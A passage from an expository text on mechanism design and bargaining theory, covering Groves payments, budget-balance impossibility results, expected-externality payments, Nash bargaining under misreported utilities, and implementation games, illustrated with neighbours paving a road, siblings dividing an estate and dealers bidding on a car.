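The designer has no alternative to the Groves payments. Suppose Sam reports −2. Ruth's payment can then depend only on whether they pave, just as the buyer's price in the house sale could depend only on the seller's report. Efficiency requires that they pave if Ruth's value is 2.01 and don't if it is 1.99. So she must be indifferent at 2, which means she must receive exactly 2 less if they pave than if they don't. That is the Groves payment, and the designer can choose only the amount that Ruth gets whether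 or not they pave.

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved this for decisions among any number of alternatives, when participants may value them in any way. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, showed that knowing some valuations are impossible doesn't help the designer, as long as a smooth path of possible valuations connects any two of them. Every convex set of valuations meets this condition, so it doesn't help to know, for example, that everyone's value is a concave function of the project's size.

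The condition fails if there are gaps between the possible values. If 3 and −2 were the only possible values, Ruth and Sam could pave whenever at least one of them reports 3, with no payments. This rule is efficient and balanced, and honesty is a dominant strategy. It works because Ruth can't have a value like 1.99, which would give her a reason to report 3 falsely.

### The cross-difference

Under Groves payments, Ruth ends up with $S(v_1,v_2) + h_1(v_2)$ and Sam with $S(v_1,v_2) + h_2(v_1)$. If the payments sum to zero, the two gains add up to the surplus itself:

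$$2S(v_1,v_2) + h_1(v_2) + h_2(v_1) = S(v_1,v_2), \quad\text{so}\quad S(v_1,v_2) = -h_2(v_1) - h_1(v_2).$$

The surplus would have to be a function of Ruth's value plus a function of Sam's. For any such sum, the effect of raising Ruth's value from −2 to 3 is the same whatever Sam's value is. But that change raises the surplus by 1 if Sam's value is −2, and by 5 if it is 3:

$$S(3,3) - S(3,-2) - S(-2,3) + S(-2,-2) = 6 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 4.$$

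Suppose two people share the cost of a project, and whether it is worth building depends on both of their values for it. An efficient rule builds the project only when their combined value exceeds its cost. If the rule also has dominant strategies and balances the budget, the surplus must be the sum of two functions, each depending on only one person's value. In such a sum, the effect of raising one person's value can't depend on the other's. But raising one person's value increases the surplus only if the project is built, which can depend on the other's value. So no efficient rule with dominant strategies balances the budget. Because values are private, the same is true of efficient rules with a truthful ex-post equilibrium.

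With three neighbours, each $h_i$ depends on the values of the other two, which gives more freedom to balance the budget. The corresponding test covers all eight combinations of 3 and −2, adding the surplus when an even number of values are −2 and subtracting it otherwise. For a yes-or-no project this gives $9 - 3\times 4 + 3 \times 0 - 0 = -3$, which is not zero, so exact balance is still impossible. When values and decisions vary smoothly, the test becomes a condition on derivatives. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, recast many questions about such rules as systems of partial differential equations.

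Some projects pass the test. Suppose three neighbours choose the height $x$ of a shared hedge, and each values it at $\theta_i x - x^2/2$. The best height is the average of the three $\theta$s, and the surplus is $(\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3)^2/6$. Each term in the expanded surplus contains at most two of the $\theta$s, so it can go into the payment of a neighbour whose $\theta$ it doesn't contain, and the budget balances exactly. With two neighbours, this fails because the term in $\theta_1\theta_2$ contains both $\theta$s. Even with three, the symmetric version of these payments can leave someone worse off than with no hedge. If the $\theta$s are 0, 1 and 1, the neighbour with $\theta = 0$ ends up at −1/3.

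### When either neighbour may refuse

If participation must be voluntary, the designer can't avoid a deficit even if she is willing to waste money. Suppose that Ruth and Sam each value the project at 3. Ruth could report any value above −3 and they would still pave. If her value really were just above −3, she would need a payment of almost 3 to be no worse off than with no deal. With a value of 3, she could get the same payment by reporting that lower value, so the designer must pay her at least 3 for reporting honestly. The same goes for Sam, so the designer must pay them at least 6 in total for a project that both of them want.

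In general, each neighbour must end up with at least the whole surplus, so the shortfall is at least $S$, as in the house sale. Gaps between possible values don't always eliminate the shortfall. If the only possible values are 3 and −2, each neighbour must still receive a payment of at least 2 when both want the road, because either could have claimed to lose 2 from it.

An efficient rule with dominant strategies can therefore avoid a deficit, as the pivot mechanism does, or be one that nobody wants to refuse, but not both. One response is to accept the pivot mechanism's flaws and reduce the waste. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) look for efficient, truthful rules that take as little money as possible from the participants without needing a subsidy, both for public projects and for allocating things like airline take-off slots. The waste may also matter less in large groups, since *Incentives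 and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) reports a result by Green and Laffont that, for a choice between two alternatives, the expected imbalance may become negligible as the group grows.

### Balancing the budget on average beliefs

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's own response is to settle for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Under Groves payments, Ruth receives Sam's actual reported value. They propose paying her instead what Sam's value would be on average, given her report and shared beliefs about Sam. This amount depends only on her own report, so Sam can pay it without affecting his own incentives. He likewise receives an amount that depends only on his report, and Ruth pays it. Every payment goes from one neighbour to the other, so the budget always balances. Economists call these expected-externality payments.

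Suppose both values are uniform between −4 and 4. If Ruth reports $r$, they pave when Sam's value is above $-r$, and what Sam gets from the decision averages

$$\int_{-r}^{4} \frac{v}{8}\,dv = 1 - \frac{r^2}{16}.$$

Ruth receives this amount and pays Sam the corresponding one, so she receives a net $(v_2^2 - v_1^2)/16$ if both are honest. With values of 3 and −2, she pays Sam 5/16, or about 313 dollars.

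Honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Reporting $r$ gives Ruth an expected payoff of $v_1(4+r)/8 - r^2/16$, plus terms that don't depend on her report. The derivative with respect to $r$ is $(v_1 - r)/8$, so she does best to report $r = v_1$.

But Sam has lost 2 and received 5/16. Before he learns Ruth's value, a neighbour with value $v$ expects a gain of

$$\frac{v^2}{16} + \frac{v}{2} + \frac13,$$

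which is negative for any value below about −0.73. Everyone with such a value would rather stay out. No other payments could fix this, because the argument that added up the gains of buyers and sellers also applies here. If everyone takes part willingly, each neighbour must expect an average gain of at least 4/3, while efficient decisions create only 4/3 for the two together.

Ruth and Sam would both sign up, though, if they were asked before they knew their own values, because each would expect to gain 2/3. The payments might suit a homeowners' association whose members agree on the rules when they buy their houses, years before anyone proposes a particular project.

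The rule also depends on what the neighbours believe. If Ruth becomes convinced that Sam is in favour, whatever his exact value, she will report 0 instead of 3, because she expects them to pave anyway and the lower report saves her 563 dollars. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note that assuming independent beliefs is very restrictive, since it means that everyone knows what everyone else believes. They prove that a weaker condition is enough when there are finitely many types.

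Correlated values can even make voluntary participation possible. *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem* (Kosenok and Severinov, 2002) builds on the side bets that made the house sale efficient when values were correlated. Without a broker to take the other side of those bets, somebody in the group has to collect what Ruth loses when her report fits badly with the others', and that person gains by making her honest report look false. This problem can be avoided if the pattern of reports always clears at least one participant of having lied alone. Kosenok and Severinov find that this condition and the one for the original bets are together necessary and sufficient for efficiency, exact balance and voluntary participation whatever the participants' payoffs. With three or more participants, none of whom has too many types, almost every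 joint distribution meets both conditions. But the designer has to know the distribution exactly, and a small mistake about it can again make people stay away.

### A hundred neighbours

Adding traders reduces the waste in sealed-offer markets, but adding participants to a shared project makes it worse, because the road is paved either for everyone or for no one.

Suppose that 100 residents share a road, and each is equally likely to be keen, with a net value of 3, or reluctant, with a net value of −2. Let $p_K$ be the chance that they pave if a particular resident reports that she is keen, and $p_R$ the chance if she reports that she is reluctant. A reluctant resident needs an average compensation of at least $2p_R$. A keen resident who posed as reluctant would collect this money and also enjoy the road, for a total gain of $5p_R$, so honesty must bring her at least as much. Since half of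 the residents are keen, the average gain per resident must be at least $2.5p_R$. Paving creates only $1.5p_K - p_R$ per resident, so without outside money

$$p_K \ge \tfrac{7}{3}\, p_R.$$

A single keen report must more than double the chance of paving. But in a group of 100, under any rule, the average resident's report can change that chance by at most 8 percentage points, which is the influence she would have in a majority vote. So $p_R$ can be at most about 6% and $p_K$ about 14%, and the residents pave at most 10% of the time, although paving is worthwhile 97% of the time. With 10,000 residents, they would pave at most 1% of the time.

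Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that if everyone must agree and values are independent, then under mild conditions the chance that the group approves an efficient project goes to zero as the group grows. This happens even in one of their examples where everyone knows from the start that the project is efficient. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar result by Rob (1989) for a polluting plant that any resident can veto, where each resident privately knows how much damage they would suffer. The 2026 paper finds that the chance of going ahead also goes to zero under rules designed to work without a single trusted estimate of the values.

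Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain the failure in terms of incentives. People who gain from a change understate their gains to avoid paying, and people who lose exaggerate their losses to collect more. The only thing that restrains them is that a lie makes the change less likely to happen, and with it whatever they stood to gain. This restraint weakens as each person's influence on the decision shrinks. They extend the result to groups in which people know a good deal about their immediate neighbours, provided that the rules ignore who made which report. In a large group, such rules either leave things much as they were or force losses on some members. (Kosenok and Severinov's rules escape this because their payments can depend on who reported what.)

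Lehrer and Neeman suggest that this helps explain why property rights are so slow to change. Geologists and oil companies agreed that an oil field yields more if its owners run it as a single unit. Yet by 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully run this way.

The size of the bill also matters. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that when taking part is voluntary and honesty is a dominant strategy, the most a designer can collect grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of people. Suppose 10,000 residents would like a footbridge, and each values it at between 0 and 100 dollars, with every amount equally likely. Together they value it at about 500,000 dollars, but no such rule collects more than about 2,300 dollars on average.

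The project fails if its cost grows in proportion to the population, as in Mailath and Postlewaite's result. Martin Hellwig found in 2003 that this problem disappears as the group grows if the cost stays fixed. Xi and Xie place the boundary between these cases at costs that grow like the square root of the population. For costs that grow more slowly, they propose building whenever total reported value exceeds a threshold slightly below its expected level. Each person pays the lowest value they could have reported without stopping the project. With a threshold one standard deviation below the expected total, the residents build the bridge 84% of the time and together pay about 1,400 dollars on average, enough to cover a cost of 1,000. As the population grows, the project becomes almost certain to go ahead if the threshold falls further below the expected total at the right speed. The designer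 needs to know only the average value, much less than most balanced rules require.

### How much a mediator would have to know

Outside information can also help a small group. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much a mediator would need to know about the total surplus to achieve the otherwise impossible combinations in dominant strategies. Nakamura considers decisions with a status quo, where each person may value the other options in any way.

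Two landowners are disputing the boundary between their fields. They could settle on the old fence or on the stream, or leave the dispute unresolved. Their values, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Eastern owner | Western owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| Stream | −3 | 8 | 5 |
| No settlement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mediator doesn't know these numbers, but she may be able to estimate roughly how much a settlement could be worth from land records and crop yields. She uses this estimate to choose a number $r$, which she announces. The owners then report their values. If the best settlement is worth at least $r/2$ in total, they adopt it, and each receives the other's reported value for it minus $r/2$. Otherwise they leave things as they are, and nobody pays anything.

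These are Groves payments with a fixed charge of $r/2$ for reaching a settlement, so honesty is dominant whatever $r$ is. Each owner ends up with $S - r/2$ if they settle and zero if they don't, so nobody is ever worse off than without a settlement. The money left over is $r - S$. With $r = 10$, they choose the fence. The eastern owner pays 7 and the western owner receives 4, so each gains 2 and the mediator is left with 3. Other choices of $r$ work out as follows:

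| Announced $r$ | Decision | Each owner gains | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Fence | 4 | −1 |
| 7 | Fence | 3.5 | 0 |
| 10 | Fence | 2 | 3 |
| 14 | Fence | 0 | 7 |
| 16 | No settlement | 0 | 0 |

The rule is efficient and avoids a deficit whenever the true surplus lies between $r/2$ and $r$, so the mediator only needs to know the surplus to within a factor of two. If she is unsure, a larger $r$ protects her against a deficit but leaves less for the owners, and if $r$ is too large, they miss a worthwhile settlement.

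Nakamura proves that the mediator can't use a wider range. Under Groves payments, each owner's gain rises by one dollar for every extra dollar of surplus. Suppose the surplus could be anywhere from $\ell$ to $r$. Each owner must gain at least zero at $\ell$, and therefore at least $r - \ell$ at $r$. The two owners together can't gain more than $r$ there, so $2(r-\ell) \le r$, and $\ell$ is at least $r/2$. With $n$ people, the same argument gives $\ell \ge \frac{n-1}{n}r$. For 100 people, the mediator would have to know the surplus to within about 1%.

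If the budget must balance exactly, she has to know the surplus exactly, because $r - S$ is zero only when $r = S$. Nakamura proves that no range of positive values is enough when there are at least two possible settlements besides the status quo. In this sense, exact balance is much more demanding than avoiding a deficit.

The result concerns ranges for the total surplus, but other kinds of knowledge can also be enough. If the mediator knew all the eastern owner's values and nothing about the western owner's, she could let the western owner choose the boundary and have him pay the eastern owner for any loss or collect any gain from her. He would then choose the fence and collect 9, and the budget would balance exactly. The information can't come from the owners themselves, because each gains 500 dollars for every 1,000 that the mediator takes off $r$. Nakamura takes the information as given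 and doesn't explain why the mediator would gather it carefully or announce it honestly.

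## An arbitrator who applies a fairness formula to reported preferences

The mediator in the boundary dispute used payments to keep both landowners honest. An arbitrator often can't make such payments and is just supposed to divide something fairly. Suppose Irene and Leo have inherited 90,000 dollars, which goes to charity if they can't agree on a split. They ask an arbitrator to propose one. She asks each of them how they feel about every possible share and puts the answers into a formula.

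### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known formula comes from John Nash, who derived it in 1950 from a few requirements, such as treating people alike when their situations are alike. It uses utilities, numbers that describe how much a person wants each outcome, taking risk into account. If the whole estate has a utility of 1 and no money has a utility of 0, a share that Irene likes exactly as much as a 60% chance of the whole estate has a utility of 0.6 for her.

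Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two utilities of an outcome, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ the utilities of having no deal. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2).$$

The two scales need not be comparable, because doubling all of Irene's utilities doubles every product and leaves the best outcome where it was.

Suppose Leo is risk-neutral, so a share $y$ of the estate has utility $y$ for him. Irene is cautious, and a share $x$ has utility $\sqrt{x}$ for her, so she likes a quarter of the estate as much as an even chance of all of it. If both report honestly, the arbitrator maximises $\sqrt{x}\,(1-x)$ at $x = 1/3$, which gives Irene 30,000 dollars and Leo 60,000. At that point, one more dollar for Irene would raise her utility by one part in 60,000 and lower Leo's by the same proportion.

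If Irene also claims to be risk-neutral, the arbitrator maximises $x(1-x)$ and gives her 45,000 dollars, which is 15,000 more than she would get by reporting her risk aversion truthfully.

### Why everyone claims not to mind risk

The same lie is best for Irene whatever Leo reports. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two people divide a single good, each person's dominant strategy is to report a linear utility function, whatever their true preferences. This result requires the arbitrator to know that neither of them enjoys risk, so that she accepts only concave reports, in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

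Let $u(x)$ be the utility that Irene reports for a share $x$, with $u(0) = 0$. The arbitrator raises Irene's share until her proportional gain from another dollar, $u'(x)/u(x)$, no longer exceeds Leo's proportional loss. For any concave report, $u(x)$ is at least $x\,u'(x)$, so her proportional gain is at most $1/x$. A linear report reaches this limit at every share, so it gives her at least as large a share as any other concave report, and she wants a larger share however cautious she is.

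Leo reasons the same way, and they always split the estate equally. The arbitrator never applies the formula to their real preferences. By the revelation principle, she could get the same result by ignoring the reports and giving each half. As with the fixed price for the house, dominant strategies exist here, but the outcome does not depend on anyone's private information.

Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that equal division gives the more cautious person a larger share than the formula would if it were applied to true preferences. Leo already has the boldest utility function the arbitrator will accept, so he cannot exaggerate his boldness.

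If the siblings may also claim to enjoy risk, Leo will claim that he does. Gómez assumes that a coin toss decides who gets the whole estate when the reported utilities are too bold for the formula to work. Suppose Irene truthfully reports $\sqrt{x}$ and Leo claims that a share $y$ gives him utility $1-\sqrt{1-y}$. The reported utilities then add up to 1 at every division, and the formula gives each sibling a reported utility of 1/2, so Irene gets a quarter of the estate and Leo gets 67,500 dollars. If Irene claimed to be bolder, she would trigger the coin toss, which she likes no better than a quarter of the estate. Any division that gives her between a quarter and a half is an equilibrium outcome. Neither sibling has a dominant strategy, and whoever can commit to a report first has the advantage.

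### Dividing several goods

With several goods, people can also misreport which goods they prefer. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, explains that they then no longer have dominant strategies, even if everyone must claim to be risk-averse or risk-neutral.

Suppose the estate consists of 40 acres and 40 cows. Irene's true utility for $a$ acres and $c$ cows is $a^{3/4}c^{1/4}$, and Leo's is $a^{1/4}c^{3/4}$, so she mainly wants land and he mainly wants cattle. If Leo claims that a cow is worth two acres to him, and Irene claims that a cow is worth one acre to her, the Nash solution gives her all the land and no cows, which is useless to her. If she instead claims that a cow is worth slightly less than two acres, just below Leo's figure, she gets all the land and almost 10 cows, so her best report depends on his.

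Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, nevertheless showed that the reporting game has Nash equilibria with attractive outcomes. For a class of formulas that includes Nash's, these include every market outcome the siblings could reach if each started with half of everything and they traded at a market price. At one cow per acre, for example, Irene wants to exchange 10 cows for 10 acres and Leo wants the opposite trade, so she ends up with 30 acres and 10 cows, and he with 10 acres and 30 cows.

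The reports that support it are false. Both siblings claim to be neutral towards risk and to value a cow and an acre equally. The arbitrator then finds any division fair if each sibling's acres and cows add up to 40, and a tie-breaking rule lets them name the one they want. Irene can't gain by changing her report, because the Nash solution always gives each side at least half of the highest utility it reports. If the solution gave Leo less than half, the arbitrator could raise the product of the reported utilities by adding a small chance that he gets everything. So Leo's acres and cows add up to at least 40 whatever Irene reports, and of the bundles left for her, she likes 30 acres and 10 cows best.

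Irene can't play this strategy if she knows only her own tastes, because the market price depends on what Leo really wants. If he also preferred land, she would have to report a different exchange rate. The equilibria for different pairs of types therefore don't combine into an ex-post equilibrium. Sobel also found equilibria in which people report nonlinear utilities, and these can lead to other outcomes.

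### Three options and no money

In the examples so far, everyone knew that each sibling wanted as much as possible of each good. Now suppose they also own a cabin, which they can sell, rent out or keep for their own use, and that each may rank these options in any order. The arbitrator chooses an option based on the two reported rankings, and picks any option that both siblings rank first. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies here as it did to Nora and Omar's hiring, so if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for both siblings, she always chooses the same sibling's favourite.

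For two people, a short proof uses what economists call option sets, or menus. Sen (2001), in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, credits the technique to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg.

For any fixed report by Irene, the options Leo can obtain by varying his own report form his menu. If honesty is dominant for him, an honest report must always get him his favourite option on the menu. Irene's report can therefore affect the outcome only by setting the menu. The menu must contain her reported favourite, because if Leo also put that option first, the formula would choose it.

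Any two of Irene's reports that rank the same option first must give Leo the same menu. Suppose that Irene most wants to sell, and that renting is on Leo's menu when she reports "sell, rent, keep" but not when she reports "sell, keep, rent". If Leo ranks renting first and selling second, they rent after the first report and sell after the second. Irene would then send the second report even if the first were true.

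A menu can't contain exactly two options either. Suppose that whenever Irene puts selling first, Leo's menu consists of selling and renting. If her true ranking is "sell, keep, rent" and Leo's is "keep, rent, sell", he picks renting, which she likes least. She would do better to claim that she most wants to keep the cabin, since they would then agree on keeping it.

That leaves menus with one option and menus with all three, and Irene's reports can't produce both kinds. Suppose the menu contains only selling when she puts selling first, and all three options when she puts renting first. If she really ranks the options "rent, sell, keep" and Leo most wants to keep the cabin, an honest report leads to keeping it, which is her worst outcome, and she could force a sale by putting selling first. So either every menu contains only Irene's favourite and she decides alone, or every menu contains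 all three options and Leo decides alone.

Sen notes that for longer lists the theorem holds as long as any two options could be someone's first and second choices, even if some rankings are impossible.

Randomising helps only a little. As *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains, Gibbard showed in 1977 that if ranking the options honestly is a dominant strategy and the rule is efficient, the arbitrator can only draw lots to choose who decides. Suppose Irene ranks the options "sell, rent, keep" and Leo ranks them "keep, rent, sell". Each gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.9 from renting and 0 from their last choice. If a coin toss chooses who decides, each expects a utility of 0.5, and they never rent the cabin out. The Nash solution, applied to their true utilities, would choose renting.

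### When only the fallback is private

The arbitrator might do better if less information were private. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, study two people who know everything about each other except how bad having no deal would be for the other. It is also common knowledge that some agreement would be better for both than no deal.

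In one example, Irene and Leo must agree on which of them gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they fail to agree. A lottery that gives Irene the dollar with probability $p$, and Leo otherwise, has utility $p$ for her and $1-p$ for him, and both know this. Neither knows how much the other values a guaranteed 25 cents. Suppose its utility is 0.45 for a cautious person and 0.25 for a risk-neutral one, so that both types prefer an even lottery to disagreement.

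If the arbitrator knew that Irene was cautious and Leo neutral, the Nash solution would maximise $(p-0.45)(1-p-0.25)$ and give her the dollar with probability 0.6. Caution helps her here because disagreement is the safe outcome. The negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* similarly advises bargainers to improve their best alternative to an agreement.

But when the fallback is private, everyone would claim to be cautious. Van Damme and Lang prove that no efficient mechanism can reward a better fallback if the frontier is linear, meaning that the two people's utilities add up to the same total in every efficient agreement, as $p$ and $1-p$ do. In any Bayes-Nash equilibrium of such a mechanism, each person's expected utility is the same for all of her types. This holds even if the two fallbacks are correlated, as long as every combination of types can occur.

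The proof treats the reports as moves in a game. An efficient mechanism always leads to an agreement, so one person's gain is the other's loss. In such a game there is a number $v$ such that Irene can guarantee herself $v$ on average with the right choice of reports, and Leo can guarantee himself $1-v$. Every type of Irene must therefore expect at least $v$ from honesty, or she would switch to the reports that guarantee it. If one type expected more, Irene's average over all her types would exceed $v$, and Leo would average less than $1-v$. Some type of Leo would then do better by switching to the reports that guarantee him $1-v$. So every type of Irene expects exactly $v$.

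The result can fail when some combinations cannot occur. Suppose it is certain that exactly one of the two is cautious. If only one person claims to be cautious, the arbitrator can give that person the dollar with probability 0.6 and otherwise give it to the other. If the two reports are the same, the arbitrator declares disagreement. Honesty gives the neutral person 0.4, while lying leads to disagreement and gives her 0.25. Honest reports never match, so they never lead to disagreement. But if there were any chance that both were cautious, honest people would sometimes end up without a deal. Van Damme and Lang also find exceptions with three people, and with two people who each have at least three types if the frontier is not linear.

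Efficient rules are easy to find here, unlike in Myerson and Satterthwaite's house sale, because the arbitrator can always order an even lottery. But she can't make the lottery depend on the fallbacks. Some solution concepts for bargaining with private information let the outcome depend on the fallbacks, but the parties then sometimes fail to agree. Van Damme and Lang doubt that people would stick to such a rule, since both would want to renegotiate whenever it left them without a deal.

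### When only the arbitrator is in the dark

Siblings may know each other's preferences well even if the arbitrator doesn't. She can then design a game that lets them use what they know. Economists say that a game implements a rule if, for every pair of preferences, its equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes the rule prescribes.

Suppose two people may have any preferences, and a rule picks one efficient outcome for each pair of preferences. Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, and separately Maskin, proved that a game can implement this rule in Nash equilibrium only if one person dictates the outcome.

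Any pair of messages from the siblings results in some option $y$, and each sibling could reach certain other options by changing only their own message. At least one of them must be able to reach every other option $x$ in this way, though it need not be the same sibling for each $x$. If neither could reach $x$, the messages would be an equilibrium when both rank $x$ first and $y$ second, and they would be stuck with $y$ although both prefer $x$.

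It follows that for every option $x$, one sibling can reach $x$ whatever the other does, because if Leo has a message that stops Irene from reaching $x$, he must be able to reach $x$ against any message of hers. Suppose Irene can do this, and $x$ is her favourite option and Leo's least favourite. In equilibrium she gets $x$, since she can reach it. Leo would prefer any other option, so Irene's equilibrium message must force $x$ whatever he sends. Therefore, for every option, one sibling can force it. The same sibling can force them all, because if Irene could force one option and Leo another, they could do so at once and the outcome would have to be both options.

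*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) extends Maskin's argument to a continuous range of policies, for games whose outcome varies continuously with the messages. It also reports Hannu Vartiainen's result that no efficient and symmetric bargaining solution, including Nash's own formula, can be the Nash equilibrium outcome of a game in this sense.

### Games with several moves

Nash equilibrium allows too many outcomes, including some that both siblings dislike. Games in which people move in turn can eliminate these if the players expect each other to respond sensibly at every point, as subgame perfect equilibrium requires. Hervé Moulin used such a game in 1984 to implement the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the best outcome each could hope for. Howard did the same for the Nash solution in 1992, and Eiichi Miyagawa's 2002 work covers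 both solutions.

A simple game shows how this can work for the 90,000 dollars. Irene and Leo each name a probability. Whoever names the higher one, $q$, proposes a division, with a coin toss breaking ties. The other sibling can accept the division or take a gamble that gives them the whole estate with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves both siblings with nothing.

In equilibrium, both name 0.618. If Leo proposes, he has to offer Irene a share with a utility of 0.618 for her, which is about 34,400 dollars. He keeps about 55,600, which is 61.8% of the estate. The division is the same if Irene proposes. A sibling who named a higher probability would only have to offer more, and one who named a lower probability would let the other make the same division. The arbitrator gets the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for their true utilities without learning those utilities.

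But the siblings have to know each other very well. If Leo thinks Irene is slightly more cautious than she is and offers her 1,000 dollars too little, she gambles, and there is a 38% chance that both get nothing. Echenique and Núñez mention that Philippe Aghion and colleagues have criticised implementation in subgame perfect equilibrium for relying on complete information.

Echenique and Núñez's own game, the multimatum, uses neither money nor lotteries. Suppose Irene and Leo want to build a shared workshop on a 9-kilometre road. She lives at kilometre 0, he lives at kilometre 4.5, and each wants it as close to home as possible. Echenique and Núñez score a location for each person by the fraction of the road that the person likes no better than that location. They define the compromise as the location where the lower of the two scores is as high as possible. Here the compromise is kilometre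 3. Irene prefers only the 3 kilometres nearer her home and Leo prefers only the 3 kilometres between 3 and 6, so both scores are 2/3.

The arbitrator doesn't know where Irene and Leo live, but she can enforce these rules. Irene offers a set of locations. Leo either picks one of them or rejects the offer and makes a final offer of a set at least as large as Irene's, from which she must pick.

Irene does best to offer the stretch from 0 to 3 and the stretch from just beyond 6 to 9, almost 6 kilometres in all. Leo's favourite point in this offer is kilometre 3. If he rejects the offer, he has to offer as much road, and any set that long contains a point at kilometre 3 or closer to Irene, to within the few metres she left out. If she offered only the first and last 2 kilometres, Leo would reject that and offer the road from 4.5 to 8.5, and she would have to pick the spot outside his house.

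Under fairly mild conditions, every subgame perfect equilibrium of this game leads to the compromise. No game can guarantee this for Nash equilibria. If Leo lived at kilometre 9, the compromise would be kilometre 4.5, so such a game would need a Nash equilibrium that leads there. If he moved to kilometre 4.5, the same messages would still be a Nash equilibrium because they lead to his favourite location, but the compromise would now be kilometre 3.

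The multimatum works only for two people, and the result depends on how the arbitrator measures the road. If she counted houses instead of kilometres, she might get a different compromise. Echenique and Núñez show that any efficient outcome can be the compromise under some measure, as long as neither person gets their favourite. The arbitrator therefore has to make her own judgement about fairness when she chooses the measure. They suggest testing the game in experiments, because people who care about fairness may not respond to an offer as the theory assumes.

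Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to the Nash solution itself. Under that solution, an arbitrator who has to give an indivisible heirloom to Irene or Leo tosses a coin. But a person who follows the standard theory of choice under risk never strictly prefers a lottery to each of its prizes. Peitler therefore defends the relative utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the utilities, scaled so that no deal counts as 0 and each person's best outcome as 1. For the 90,000 dollars, the arbitrator would maximise $\sqrt{x} + 1 - x$ and give Irene only 22,500, less than she gets under the other two formulas.

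In Peitler's game, each sibling proposes an outcome and states its utility for both of them. If the proposals are identical, the arbitrator adopts the outcome. If they differ, she tests the one with the higher total stated utility, and if the totals are equal, there is no deal. In the test, each sibling can accept the outcome or take a gamble that gives them everything with a probability equal to the utility stated for them. The sibling who didn't propose the outcome decides first.

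Suppose Irene departs from the equilibrium proposal, whose utilities of 0.5 and 0.75 add up to 1.25, and asks for an equal division. The true utilities of that division, 0.71 and 0.5, add up to only 1.21, so she has to exaggerate to get it tested. If she overstates Leo's utility, he gains by gambling. If she overstates her own, Leo knows she would gamble when her turn came and leave him with nothing, so he gambles first.

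The game works for any number of people, provided that they know each other's utilities, that some optimal outcome leaves everyone better off than no deal, and that each person's best outcome is worth nothing to the others. But it can't reach every outcome the formula allows, and Peitler proves that no game for two people can. If Irene and Leo are both neutral towards risk, every division of the money has the same total utility, including those that give one of them everything. Suppose a game had one equilibrium in which Irene gets everything and another in which Leo does. If Irene plays her strategy from the first, Leo gets nothing whatever he does, and likewise for Irene if Leo plays his from the second. If both play these strategies, neither can gain by changing, so the game also has an equilibrium in which both get nothing. Peitler's game avoids this by leaving out the divisions in which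 someone gets nothing.

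## Deals in which each side knows something about the other's value

In all the cases so far, a deal's value to a person depended only on her own type. But when a used car is sold, the seller knows how often the engine has failed, which affects the car's value to the buyer. The buyer may be a dealer who knows that prices for this model are about to rise, which affects the car's value to a seller who could keep it for another year. Economists call values interdependent when a participant's value depends partly on what the others know.

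### When a lie changes what the car seems to be worth

Suppose two dealers, Vera and Walt, want to buy the car. Vera has inspected the engine and Walt the bodywork, and each has rated the part they inspected between 0 and 1. If Vera's rating is $v$ and Walt's is $w$, the car is worth $v + \beta w$ to her and $w + \beta v$ to him. With $\beta = 0$, values are private, and with $\beta = 1$, the car is worth the same to both.

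Suppose two dealers, Vera and Walt, rate a car at $v$ and $w$, and it is worth $v + \beta w$ to Vera and $w + \beta v$ to Walt. Whoever reports the higher rating gets the car and pays $1+\beta$ times the other's report. If $\beta$ is 1/2, Vera's rating is 0.6 and Walt's is 0.4, the car is worth 0.8 to her and 0.7 to him. When both report honestly, Vera gets it for 0.6 and gains 0.2. In general, her gain from winning against an honest Walt is $v + \beta w - (1+\beta)w = v - w$, so she wants to win exactly when her rating is higher. The same reasoning applies to Walt, so honesty is an ex-post equilibrium. The rule is also efficient, because the dealer with the higher rating values the car more.

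Honesty is not a dominant strategy, though. Suppose Walt's true rating is 0 but he reports 0.5. If Vera is honest, she pays 0.75 for a car worth only 0.6 to her. With private values, a lie by Walt could change her price but not what the car was worth to her, so she could judge the price without trusting him. Here the price suits her only if his report is true.

Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, ask when an auction like this can have dominant strategies, which here must be best whatever the others know as well as whatever they do. Suppose ratings come in tenths and $\beta$ is 1/2. The car may turn out to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1 to a dealer with a rating of 0.5, and anything from 0.6 to 1.1 to a dealer with a rating of 0.6. If reporting 0.6 gives a better chance of winning than reporting 0.5, the price per unit of extra chance must be at most 0.6, or the dealer with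 the higher rating might regret paying it. It must also be at least 1, or the dealer with the lower rating might regret not paying it. No price meets both conditions, so the two reports must give the same chance. The same argument applies to every pair of neighbouring ratings, so a dealer's report can't affect his chance of winning.

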